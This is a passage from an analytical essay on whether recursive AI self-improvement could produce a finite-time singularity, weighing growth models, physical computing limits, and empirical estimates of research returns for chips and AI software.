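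The choice of equation matters for the date of infinity as well. Ord considers a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Anyone who fitted the equation with $r$ above 1 to these figures would conclude that growth was hyperbolic and would reach infinity at a finite date. But if the monthly rate simply kept rising by ten percentage points, the level would grow roughly as

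$$A(t) = e^{0.05t^2}$$

with $t$ in months. This is faster than any exponential, and it never reaches infinity at a finite date.

Ord therefore argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a finite-time singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, because later growth could always be fast or slow enough to change the outcome. He still counts it as evidence for an explosion if a 1% rise in capability speeds up progress by more than 1%, and as evidence against one if the speedup is smaller. He would also want to know how that percentage has been changing and how much AI developers can shorten each round of improvement. Jones's equation leaves out the length of these rounds because it treats every improvement as taking effect immediately.

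## Physical ceilings and the time each round of improvement takes

Jones's equation leaves out two kinds of limit. A ceiling on capability forces growth to level off eventually. With a minimum time for each round of improvement, capability can keep rising forever but cannot reach infinity on any particular date.

### Thorstad's argument from computer chips

Thorstad bases his physical argument on the expected end of Moore's law. Packing more transistors into the same area means putting more energy through the circuit, which eventually overheats. New chip plants cost billions of dollars, so it is getting harder to meet targets by spending more. By his figure, the transistors in the best circuits are only ten times as wide as a typical atom, which makes them hard to manufacture and allows quantum effects to interfere. He concludes that every route to better AI will eventually meet similar obstacles,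 and that growth will probably slow while people look for ways around them.

The comparison with atoms overstates how small transistors are. The names of chip generations, such as "3 nanometre", no longer describe the size of a transistor. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the distance between neighbouring transistor gates in a 3-nanometre process at 48 nanometres, which is more than 200 silicon atoms. On the H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, transistors are about 100 nanometres apart on average. Thorstad's figure may fit the thinnest part of a transistor, but whole transistors could still shrink a good deal. The industry expects this to happen slowly, and its roadmap has the distance between gates falling only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037.

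The cost of chip plants is an economic limit, and it would loosen if AI made construction cheaper or the economy larger. Heat is a more fundamental limit, and physicists can calculate the minimum heat a computation must produce.

### The energy cost of computing

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why. The laws of physics never destroy information, so the contents of an erased bit have to go somewhere, and they end up in the random motion of molecules. The minimum energy per erased bit is

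$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At 20°C this comes to about $2.8 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), so one joule pays for at most $3.6 \times 10^{20}$ erasures.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this limit to estimate a ceiling for AI. An arithmetic operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one erases eight bits, and intermediate steps bring the total to about ten. One joule could then power roughly $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Chips performed about $10^{13}$ per joule in 2025, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or between 21 and 22 doublings. This estimate depends heavily on how many bits each operation erases. If every transistor in a processor erases a bit, *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* finds room for only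 about a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings.

Conventional silicon chips will probably stop well short of Landauer's limit. To hold a bit reliably, a transistor needs roughly 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. Chips also use energy to charge the wires that carry data, and Ho and colleagues think the wires now use more than the transistors. They ran simulations with a plausible range for each of these quantities. Their central estimate is that chips could become 207 times more energy-efficient than the H100, or 7.7 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, that would take about 21 years. One standard deviation in either direction changes the estimate by a factor of five, giving a range from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

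This estimate assumes that a chip loses the energy stored in each transistor and wire when they switch. Reversible computing avoids much of that waste by using only steps that can run backwards, so no information is lost. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that such steps are enough for any computation, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply to all computing. But chips would need a substantial redesign to make reversible computing practical, and Ho and colleagues leave it out of their estimate.

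A ceiling on energy efficiency also sets a minimum price for computing. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free and reached the 207-fold ceiling while electricity prices stayed the same, computing would be about 2,300 times cheaper, which is about 11 doublings of computing per dollar. That limits how much computing a fixed budget can buy, but a larger budget could still buy more chips and power.

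### Converting the room into doublings

Forethought estimates how much effective compute could grow through better software, better chip technology and more chips. It describes the work as a rough research note.

The estimate for chip production is based on energy. In 2025, AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these would allow about five orders of magnitude of growth. Capturing all the energy the Sun emits would add nine more.

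For software, Forethought starts with the human brain, which performs about $10^{24}$ operations in a lifetime of learning. It assumed that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take $10^{29}$ operations. Software could therefore become at least five orders of magnitude more efficient by matching the brain. Forethought then adds between four and ten more, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution probably didn't find the best possible learning algorithm. The midpoint of the total is 12. This is the weakest of the three estimates because no law of physics supports it. It is also the most important one for a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens without more or better chips.

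Lloyd's limit comes from quantum mechanics. A system with energy $E$ can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations per second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. For one kilogram of matter, with a total energy of $mc^2$, the limit is $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. Lloyd calls a computer running at this limit the "ultimate laptop". It would be unusable, because its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, and correcting even a very low rate of errors would take about as much power as the Sun produces. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit per atom would be limited to about $10^{40}$ operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* tightens Lloyd's bound by three orders of magnitude for parallel computing and nine for serial, but the original bound is so high that this hardly matters.

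| Ceiling | Remaining room | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of current chip technology | 207-fold | 7.7 |
| Energy efficiency at Landauer's limit | 3-million-fold | 21 to 22 |
| Number of chips, using solar power on Earth | $10^5$-fold | 17 |
| Number of chips, using all the Sun's energy | $10^{14}$-fold | 47 |
| Efficiency of AI software | $10^{12}$-fold | 40 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, compared with a computer of 2000 | $10^{30}$-fold | 100 |

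These are doublings of computing or efficiency, and a trillionfold rise in effective compute would not make a system a trillion times more intelligent. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that all 12 orders of magnitude gained from software would equal about four jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if capabilities keep responding to effective compute as they have so far.

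### Near and distant ceilings

A distant ceiling has almost no effect on growth today. Under the logistic equation, the percentage growth rate is $k(1 - A/K)$, where $A$ is the current level and $K$ is the ceiling. If software starts 40 doublings below its ceiling, after 36 doublings it is at one sixteenth of $K$, and growth is about 6% slower than with no ceiling. Chip efficiency has 7.7 doublings left, so its growth would be 15% slower after five doublings and 62% slower after seven.

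The logistic curve may be too favourable to defenders of the singularity hypothesis, because progress could become harder long before it nears its limit. Suppose instead that the growth rate is proportional to the number of doublings left. The first doubling then slows growth by 13% if there were 7.7 to go, but by only 2.5% if there were 40. Even on this assumption, software with 40 doublings left would complete 20 of them, a millionfold rise, before its growth rate fell by half.

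The existence of a ceiling therefore gives little reason to expect a slowdown soon. Thorstad's argument is strongest for conventional chips, which seem to be near a limit, and much weaker for software. To extend it, he would need evidence of a nearer ceiling on software. Ord suggests several candidates. The best possible neural network might fall far short of the best possible algorithm, training data leave out much that people never put into words, and the AI system that starts the process might have flaws that stall it early. Any of these could stop an explosion well before physical limits did, though nobody has measured how close any of these limits is.

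More room also allows a higher top speed, because an accelerating loop has longer to speed up. In the example with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.7$, the growth rate rises about fivefold over eight doublings and about 4,000-fold over 40. Forethought thinks AI progress could conceivably become 100 times as fast as in recent years, with effective compute doubling every day or so. If that is the maximum, growth in the 40-doubling case would reach it after 22 doublings, 18 doublings before the ceiling.

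### Faster than every exponential, but never infinite

Ord's main contribution is to separate growth that accelerates from growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. When the growth equation is a power of $A$, as in Jones's model, the two always go together. Ord considers the more general equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A)$$

where $f$ can be any positive function. Climbing a small distance $dA$ takes a time $dA/f(A)$, so the time to climb from the starting level $A_0$ to infinity is

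$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If this total is finite, the model has a singularity at $t^*$. For $f(A) = A^2$, starting from 1, the total is exactly one unit of time. But for

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A \log A$$

the total is infinite, so the curve never gets there. The percentage growth rate is $\log A$, which rises without limit, so the curve still overtakes every exponential.

If $A$ starts at 10 and we scale the equation so that $\log A$ doubles every year, $A$ is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and $10^{32}$ after five. This growth is very fast, but $A$ is still finite at every date.

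Growth of this kind could occur if $A$ is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slightly, in proportion to the logarithm of $A$, because researchers learn a little from one another's work. Kurzweil, one of the people who did most to popularize the singularity, preferred this equation to a hyperbolic one for a similar reason, and also because infinite knowledge seemed hard to get out of a finite world. He therefore did not expect a singularity in the mathematical sense.

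Ord admits that the equation covers only a narrow range of cases. If the growth rate depended slightly more strongly on $A$, $A$ would again reach infinity in finite time, and if easy ideas ran out slightly faster, growth would stop accelerating. The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time that improvements take.

### Generation time

Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. In his example, a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker 30 metres away, and the sound grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time it takes to cross the gap. A continuous equation describes such short steps well enough, but a round of AI improvement can last months or years.

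If each round adds $A^2$ to $A$ and takes a year, a system that starts at 1 reaches 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first four years, and more than 3 million in the fifth. If $A$ instead grew continuously at a rate of $A^2$ per year, it would reach infinity after one year, when the system with yearly rounds is only at 2. With yearly rounds $A$ never reaches infinity, because by any date the system has completed a finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain.

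To reach infinity, a system has to complete infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must keep getting shorter. Let $T_n$ be the length of round $n$ and $A_n$ the capability after it. Ord proves that there is a singularity if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad A_n \to \infty$$

A singularity requires both conditions: the first is that all the rounds together take a finite time, and the second is that capability rises without bound.

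Rounds can shrink towards zero and still fail the first condition. If they last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length is infinite, and there is no singularity however much each round adds to capability. If round $n$ instead lasts $1/n^{1.01}$, all the rounds together take only about 100 times as long as the first, and a singularity follows even if round $n$ adds just $1/n$ to capability. The tenth rounds of the two schedules differ in length by only about 2%, so nobody could tell from early measurements which schedule a laboratory was on.

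Doubling times are not a reliable test for a singularity. In the example with yearly rounds, each round contains more doublings than the last, so the doubling time falls towards zero, but there is no singularity because the rounds never get shorter.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Rewriting the scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, can already take just seconds. But such changes affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and would soon run out if nothing else improved. Improving training methods takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. Forethought estimates the main delays at about three months to train a new leading model, many months to get new chip technology into production, and years to build a chip plant. AI could shorten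 each of these delays, but probably not to zero.

### Solomonoff's doublings with a floor

Solomonoff's example, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last, can show how much a minimum generation time matters. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes Yudkowsky's familiar 1996 version, in which the first doubling takes two years.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff assumed that the price of computing at first halves every four years and that the AI research community grows at a rate that depends on spending. His equations reach infinity after 4.6, 11.1 or 21.5 years, depending on the level of spending. He took this as a sign that the equations would break down before then. He thought that "infinity is a bit high", but that at least a hundredfold growth in about 11 years was very likely.

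The table uses the familiar version, and adds a case in which no doubling can take less than three months.

| Rise in computing speed | No minimum | Three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 years | 2 years |
| 16-fold | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| Thousandfold (10 doublings) | a day and a half before year 4 | 5.25 years |
| Millionfold (20 doublings) | two minutes before year 4 | 7.75 years |
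| Trillionfold (40 doublings) | about a ten-thousandth of a second before year 4 | 12.75 years |
| Infinite | 4 years | never |

With no minimum doubling time, almost all the growth comes in the last few days, when a laboratory would have to design, manufacture and install new computers within hours and then within seconds. The three-month minimum removes both this absurdity and the singularity, but it delays the thousandfold rise by only 15 months. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, that rise would have taken 20 years.

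A longer minimum slows growth much more. If no doubling can take less than a year, the thousandfold rise takes 11 years and the millionfold rise takes 21. That is close to what Bostrom would call a slow takeoff. Since Solomonoff's example concerns computing hardware, a minimum of a year or more may be more realistic until AI speeds up chip manufacturing.

A near ceiling would limit growth even more. If every gain had to come from the energy efficiency of conventional chips, growth would stop at about 207-fold, well short of thousandfold. With the three-month minimum, it would reach that ceiling after about 4.7 years. Landauer's limit would allow growth until just after year 8.

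### A delay with growing gains

In the table above, each round brings one doubling. Li and colleagues examined what happens when there is a fixed delay but the gain from each round can grow. They began with Jones's equation for fully automated research and assumed that an improvement adds to the AI workforce only after a deployment time $D$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A(t)^{1-\beta}\,\big[k\,A(t-D)\big]^{\lambda}$$

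Here $c$ and $k$ are constants. The difficulty of finding new ideas depends on how good software is now, while the amount of research labour depends on how good it was a time $D$ ago.

They proved that any fixed delay, however short, prevents a singularity, whatever the returns to research. The proof rests on a change of variable. Writing $B = A^{\beta}$ and $r = \lambda/\beta$ turns the equation into

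$$\frac{dB}{dt} = C\,B(t-D)^{r}$$

where $C$ is another constant. During any period of length $D$, the right-hand side depends only on values from the period before, which are already known and finite. $B$ therefore rises by a finite amount in each period, and only finitely many periods pass before any given date.

If $r$ is above 1, growth still outpaces every exponential. In the long run, $\log A$ is multiplied by $r$ in every period of length $D$. With a delay of three months and $r = 1.386$, the value Li and colleagues use for illustration, $\log A$ eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A system that had improved a millionfold would then reach a trillionfold about six months later. $A \log A$ produces the same type of growth, but here the result no longer depends on choosing one special equation.

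The delay slows early growth considerably. Li and colleagues use an initial growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. Without a delay, their equation gives a thousandfold rise after 15.5 months and reaches infinity after 16.7. Solving it numerically with a three-month delay, and with capability constant before the start, gives a thousandfold rise after about 33 months and a millionfold rise after about 43. The delay roughly doubles the wait for a thousandfold rise, but that rise still comes in under three years.

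The theorem covers a model in which all of AI's contribution to research arrives after a delay, and Li and colleagues note that it doesn't extend to systems with an additional, immediate feedback channel. It also assumes that the delay is fixed. If AI shortened each round, Ord's theorem would apply instead, and reaching infinity would again depend on whether the total time of all the rounds was finite.

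### Four phases of an explosion

Ord thinks that a minimum generation time and a ceiling could together produce an explosion in four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The percentage growth rate climbs, so growth accelerates.
3. Research is fully automated and the rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
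4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

Solomonoff's example with the three-month minimum follows this pattern. The first doubling takes two years, growth accelerates until year 3.75, and every doubling after that takes three months. With a ceiling 40 doublings above the start, growth would level off around year 13.

The steady growth in the third phase depends on Ord's assumption that each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If the factor grew, as it does in the model with a fixed delay, growth would keep accelerating until the ceiling took effect. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI laboratories to report their generation times, which would help show how long the second phase could last.

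This path contains no singularity, and its percentage growth rate rises only in the second phase. In the example, that phase accounts for a 16-fold rise at most, and the rest of the trillionfold increase comes from steady exponential growth. Thorstad would still have to count this as growth he doubts, because his objections cover sustained exponential growth through many orders of magnitude.

Physical limits are therefore a weak objection to a large but finite rise. Any ceiling rules out an infinite rise, and so does any fixed minimum time per round. But a ceiling rules out a thousandfold rise only if it is less than ten doublings away, and the rise is slow only if each round takes something like a year. Conventional chips may meet both conditions, but there is no comparable evidence that software does. Like Chalmers, Hutter thought that physics probably rules out a singularity only in the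 strict sense. He reasoned that computers were still very far from the physical limits, though engineering difficulties might end the process much earlier.

Ord points out that if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. He thinks this alone would introduce many of the dangers people associate with an intelligence explosion.

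## Records of research productivity

Progress could slow well before it reaches physical limits, because each step takes more research than the last. Economists have measured how quickly this happens for computer chips, medicines and crops, and other researchers have done the same for AI software. Thorstad uses the economists' data to argue that research productivity falls almost everywhere. Defenders of an intelligence explosion use similar data to estimate $r$, the returns to research.

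### Chips, drugs and crops

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the best-known measurements in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Jones is also the author of the equation behind the growth models. They define

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{percentage growth rate of the technology}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so higher pay isn't counted as more research. If a technology keeps improving by the same percentage each year while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity has halved.

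Moore's law is the most striking case. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, but Thorstad cites a finding that sustaining this pace took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Research effort grew by 7% a year, so research productivity halved roughly every ten years.

Thorstad adds two examples. Scannell and colleagues (2012) report that US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Alston and colleagues (2000) report that developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. Each dollar therefore bought a little over half as much growth in 1991 as in 1971.

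Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The fish in the shallows are easy to fool, so they are caught first. Later catches take hours, then days or weeks, because the remaining fish are shrewder and live deeper. In his view, the problem got harder; researchers did not become lazy, poorly educated or overpaid. He therefore thinks the cognitive advantages of AI systems, such as greater memory, don't remove the difficulty, because these systems would still face the same hard problems.

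The drug figures probably reflect other effects as well as this one, since stricter approval rules also raise the cost of each new drug. But research has become harder in all three fields, and Thorstad seems right to expect the same of AI research.

### From falling productivity to $r$

In Jones's model, if research effort grows at a steady rate, the technology eventually grows $r$ times as fast. Turning this around gives a simple way to estimate $r$ from historical data:

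$$r \approx \frac{\text{growth rate of the technology}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method. They apply it to Bloom and colleagues' data on total factor productivity, the output that the US economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. From 1948 to 2014 it grew by 1.41% a year, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year:

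$$r \approx \frac{1.41}{5.15} \approx 0.27$$

Each doubling of research effort raised productivity by about a quarter of a doubling. At this rate, the country would need about 13 times as many researchers to double productivity. A self-improvement loop with returns this low would slow quickly.

The same calculation for chips gives a very different $r$, about 5. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, a rise of about three-million-fold. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is only about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of capacity needed roughly 14% more research than the one before, and these increases compounded into the eighteenfold fall in productivity.

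Forethought cites similar earlier estimates by Tom Davidson of about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, between 2006 and 2022. It warns that both may be somewhat too high.

Thorstad's prime example of falling productivity therefore comes from a field whose returns, $r$, were far above the threshold of 1, so the eighteenfold fall is no evidence that $r$ was below 1. Those high returns do not show that AI systems designing chips would set off an explosion. As Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom and colleagues count all research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. If AI multiplied only the people, the returns would be lower.

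A more basic weakness of the figures for the whole economy is that productivity and research effort rose together so steadily that it is almost impossible to separate $\lambda$, the effect of adding researchers, from $\beta$, the speed at which ideas get harder to find. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 66 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for this purpose. They could not even rule out, at the usual standard of statistical significance, that research effort had no effect on productivity. That would be strange, but rejecting it requires grounds other than these data.

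### Estimates from software

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has the most detailed record of any software in the study. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform, and Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests per day. For output, they measured how much less computing the program needed to play at a given strength. Testing grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%, so the naive method gives an $r$ of about 2.4. When they fitted a version of Jones's equation with random variation to the full record, they estimated $r$ at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

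The two methods put Stockfish on opposite sides of the threshold. Simple division assumes that progress has settled into its long-run relation to effort, so it treats temporarily fast progress as permanent. On the fitted values, testing that grows by 23% a year could sustain progress of only about 19% a year, and Stockfish was improving much faster than that. The fitted value is not significantly below 1, so it is not conclusive either. Much of Stockfish's progress also came in a single jump in 2020, when developers began using a small neural network to evaluate positions.

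For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had data only on the average rate of progress. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | $r$ by simple division | Fitted $r$ (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
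| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. That result is less solid than it looks, because Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time from the usual two years for Moore's law and a remark in another paper that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

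Computer vision is another case where we can infer little about $r$ from a fall in productivity. If efficiency doubled every nine months and $r$ was 1.45, the number of authors doubled about every 13 months, or rose roughly 600-fold in ten years. With steady progress, research productivity by Bloom and colleagues' measure fell by the same factor, far more than it fell for chips in four decades. The estimated returns are still above 1 because efficiency rose about 10,000-fold over the same ten years.

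A draft of *Rebooting the Singularity* listed these estimates as 1.51 for linear programming and 0.082 for the bottom of the computer vision range. A reader pointed out that the figures should be 1.08 and 0.82. The table in *Estimating Idea Production* confirms the correction for computer vision. The 1.51 is a real estimate, but it comes from simple division. Kirk-Giannini replied that he had meant to use the simple estimates throughout, because they depend less on the choice of model. Erdil and colleagues recommend against the simple estimates because simple division relies on the same model and adds problems of its own, and the chess record supports their recommendation.

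### Estimates for an automated loop

A forecast needs the value of $r$ for AI systems that do all the research on AI software while the hardware stays fixed, and none of these fields matches that case exactly. In its 2025 report on the software intelligence explosion, Forethought adjusted the available estimates to bring them closer to that case.

Forethought took the figures for computer vision and the other fields and added a rough one for algorithms in general. The efficiency of algorithms on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an $r$ of 4. Forethought advises taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt". It then raised its estimate to account for two kinds of progress missing from the data. Developers also improve models after their main training, for example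 by giving them better tools, which might double $r$. New abilities that don't appear as efficiency gains might double it again. Its best guess for $r$ was about 1 to 4.

Forethought then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because AI developers made this progress while their computing power was growing rapidly. The three adjustments are judgements, and the last one moves much of the range below the threshold.

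Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added language models. Measuring effort by the number of published papers, they found central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimate for language models was the highest, and its 90% range, from about 1.1 to 3.2, was the only one entirely above 1.

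They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's own resources. Between 2022 and 2025 the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models rose about threefold. Ho and Whitfill gave computing a weight of two thirds, its approximate share of research spending. Dividing output growth by the weighted growth of the inputs gives an $r$ of about 0.96:

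$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

(The growth rates here are natural logarithms, so 1.1 means a threefold rise.)

The weight on computing matters even more once AI does the research, because in a software-only loop the number of AI researchers grows but the computing power for experiments does not. If researchers account for a third of the research input, doubling their number counts as only a third of a doubling in total input. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which turns 1.2 to 1.9 into 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.96 into about 0.3, so every central estimate falls below 1. The division assumes a particular formula for how labour and computing combine, and the reduction would be smaller if AI researchers found ways to learn more from experiments that need less computing power.

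### The 2026 estimate by Chan and colleagues

Chan and colleagues built on Ho and Whitfill's work in September 2026. Their paper's 22 authors include deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Davidson and Daniel Eth, who wrote Forethought's 2025 report. Chan and colleagues argue that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, that preliminary evidence suggests this could trigger an intelligence explosion, and that governments should start preparing before anyone knows for certain.

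To estimate diminishing returns, they average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields and get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, which makes $r$ about 1.39. With full automation, each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. They leave shortages of computing power and data out of this calculation and discuss them separately.

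The value of $\lambda$ is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should keep the gain below double. The value is probably this high because the data can't determine $\lambda$ well. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' 90% range ran from 0.29 to 6.0.

This affects the timetable more than the threshold, because the pace of acceleration depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$. Solving the equation exactly, instead of adding up whole doublings, gives about 15 months for progress to become ten times faster. If $r$ stays at 1.39 but $\lambda$ is 1, it takes 21 months, and if $\lambda$ is 0.5, it takes 42. Even an exact estimate of $r$ would leave the speed of an explosion uncertain by a factor of almost three.

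### Weaknesses in the data

The number of researchers is a poor measure of research effort. The 600-fold rise in computer vision researchers comes from a count that includes only papers that also involve deep learning, a technique few people used in 2012. Someone who had worked on vision for twenty years and then switched to deep learning would appear as a new researcher. If true effort had doubled every 18 months instead of every 13, simple division would give an $r$ of 2 instead of 1.45. If it had doubled every 8 months, $r$ would be 0.9.

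It is hard to decide which researchers to count, because a broad count includes people whose work had nothing to do with the result and a narrow one leaves out the sources of borrowed ideas. Language models, for instance, rely on "residual connections", a design that owes much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that including academic research would probably raise $r$, because universities have expanded their AI research more slowly than companies have. Similarly, Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light but could not work out how to count all the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

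The growth of computing power creates a bias that is easier to predict. Some improvements save much more computing in large training runs than in small ones. Chan and colleagues take this point from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues. Their example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains at high computing power and fairly small ones at low. Suppose that a new design halves the computing needed for a small training run but cuts it tenfold for a very large one. As developers move to larger runs, the measured efficiency gain rises from twofold to tenfold without any further innovation. With the hardware fixed, those extra gains would stop, so the historical data make $r$ look higher than it would be in a software-only loop.

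Other omissions make $r$ look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, as Forethought noted. They also don't account for AI researchers becoming more capable as well as more numerous.

A past average may also hide a decline. If a field's $r$ was 1.9 over the first half of its growth in effort and 0.9 over the second, its average would be 1.4, and a single average rate of progress would not reveal the decline. The computer vision record covers about 13 doublings of efficiency. If AI software behaves like computer vision, that record is some guide to a thousandfold rise, which takes ten doublings. The records for reinforcement learning and linear programming cover only four and three doublings. All three records are shorter than the 40 doublings that Forethought thinks software may have left.

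Automation would also take the model far outside the conditions economists developed and tested it for, in which research effort grows by a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer could already produce about $10^{13}$ tokens (the pieces of text that language models write) a day. If expert-level AI researchers cost as much to run as today's systems and needed about 500,000 tokens for a day's work, that would be enough for 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten, while leading AI companies now employ thousands of human researchers. Nobody has data on what happens when a field's workforce grows a thousandfold almost at once. Some discoveries also have to wait for others, however many researchers there are.

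The records strongly support Thorstad's claim that ideas get harder to find, including in AI software, but they don't establish that $r$ is below 1. Estimates based on paper counts are mostly above 1, though correcting for computing power can bring them below it. A central value of 1.39 stays above 1 when divided by 1.3 but not when divided by 2 or 3, and no one has measured how large the correction should be. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a different model and puts the returns for efficiency at 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. It is hard to justify much confidence in either acceleration or a slowdown on this evidence alone.

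Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from historical data and should run experiments instead. One proposal is to give different researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each improves the software. Another is to test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, which would show how far small experiments can replace large ones. Testing this at the largest scale would require enough computing power to train a leading model, so only a few organisations could do it.

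## Measuring machine intelligence and its returns to computing power

The returns to research, $r$, describe how efficient AI software becomes, and efficiency has a natural unit. A program that needs half the computing power for the same job is twice as efficient. The singularity hypothesis is about intelligence, which has no such unit. This is also a problem for Thorstad's fifth reason for doubt, that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it, because comparing the two growth rates requires a number for each.

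### Computing power in five fields

Thorstad's main evidence comes from fields that rely heavily on computers. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in five such fields and fitted a line to the data for each. Performance rose by a roughly fixed amount each time computing power rose tenfold.

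| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Average error | 0.33°F less | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% |

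Computing power grew exponentially in all five fields, from 38% a year in chess to 145% in protein folding, but performance grew only linearly. The computing power used for US weather forecasts rose nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of a three-day forecast fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Thorstad concludes that on almost any measure, exponential growth in computing has brought linear gains at best.

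Some of these records contain little data. The protein-folding line is based on five data points, because hardly any of the roughly 200 papers that Thompson and colleagues checked reported how much computing they used. They planned to study four oil companies but could use only BP, because two had too little data and they didn't trust the figures for a third. The evidence for chess, Go and weather is better. Engineers in these fields also test the effect of computing power directly, for example by letting a forecasting program run for two hours instead of one.

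A bigger problem is the choice of measures. Three of the five can't show sustained exponential growth, because a protein score of 60 out of 100 can't double, nor can a drilling success rate of 60%, and a forecast error can't fall below zero. The other two are Elo ratings, which have no ceiling but are logarithmic, so exponential growth appears as a straight line.

### Ranks, differences and ratios

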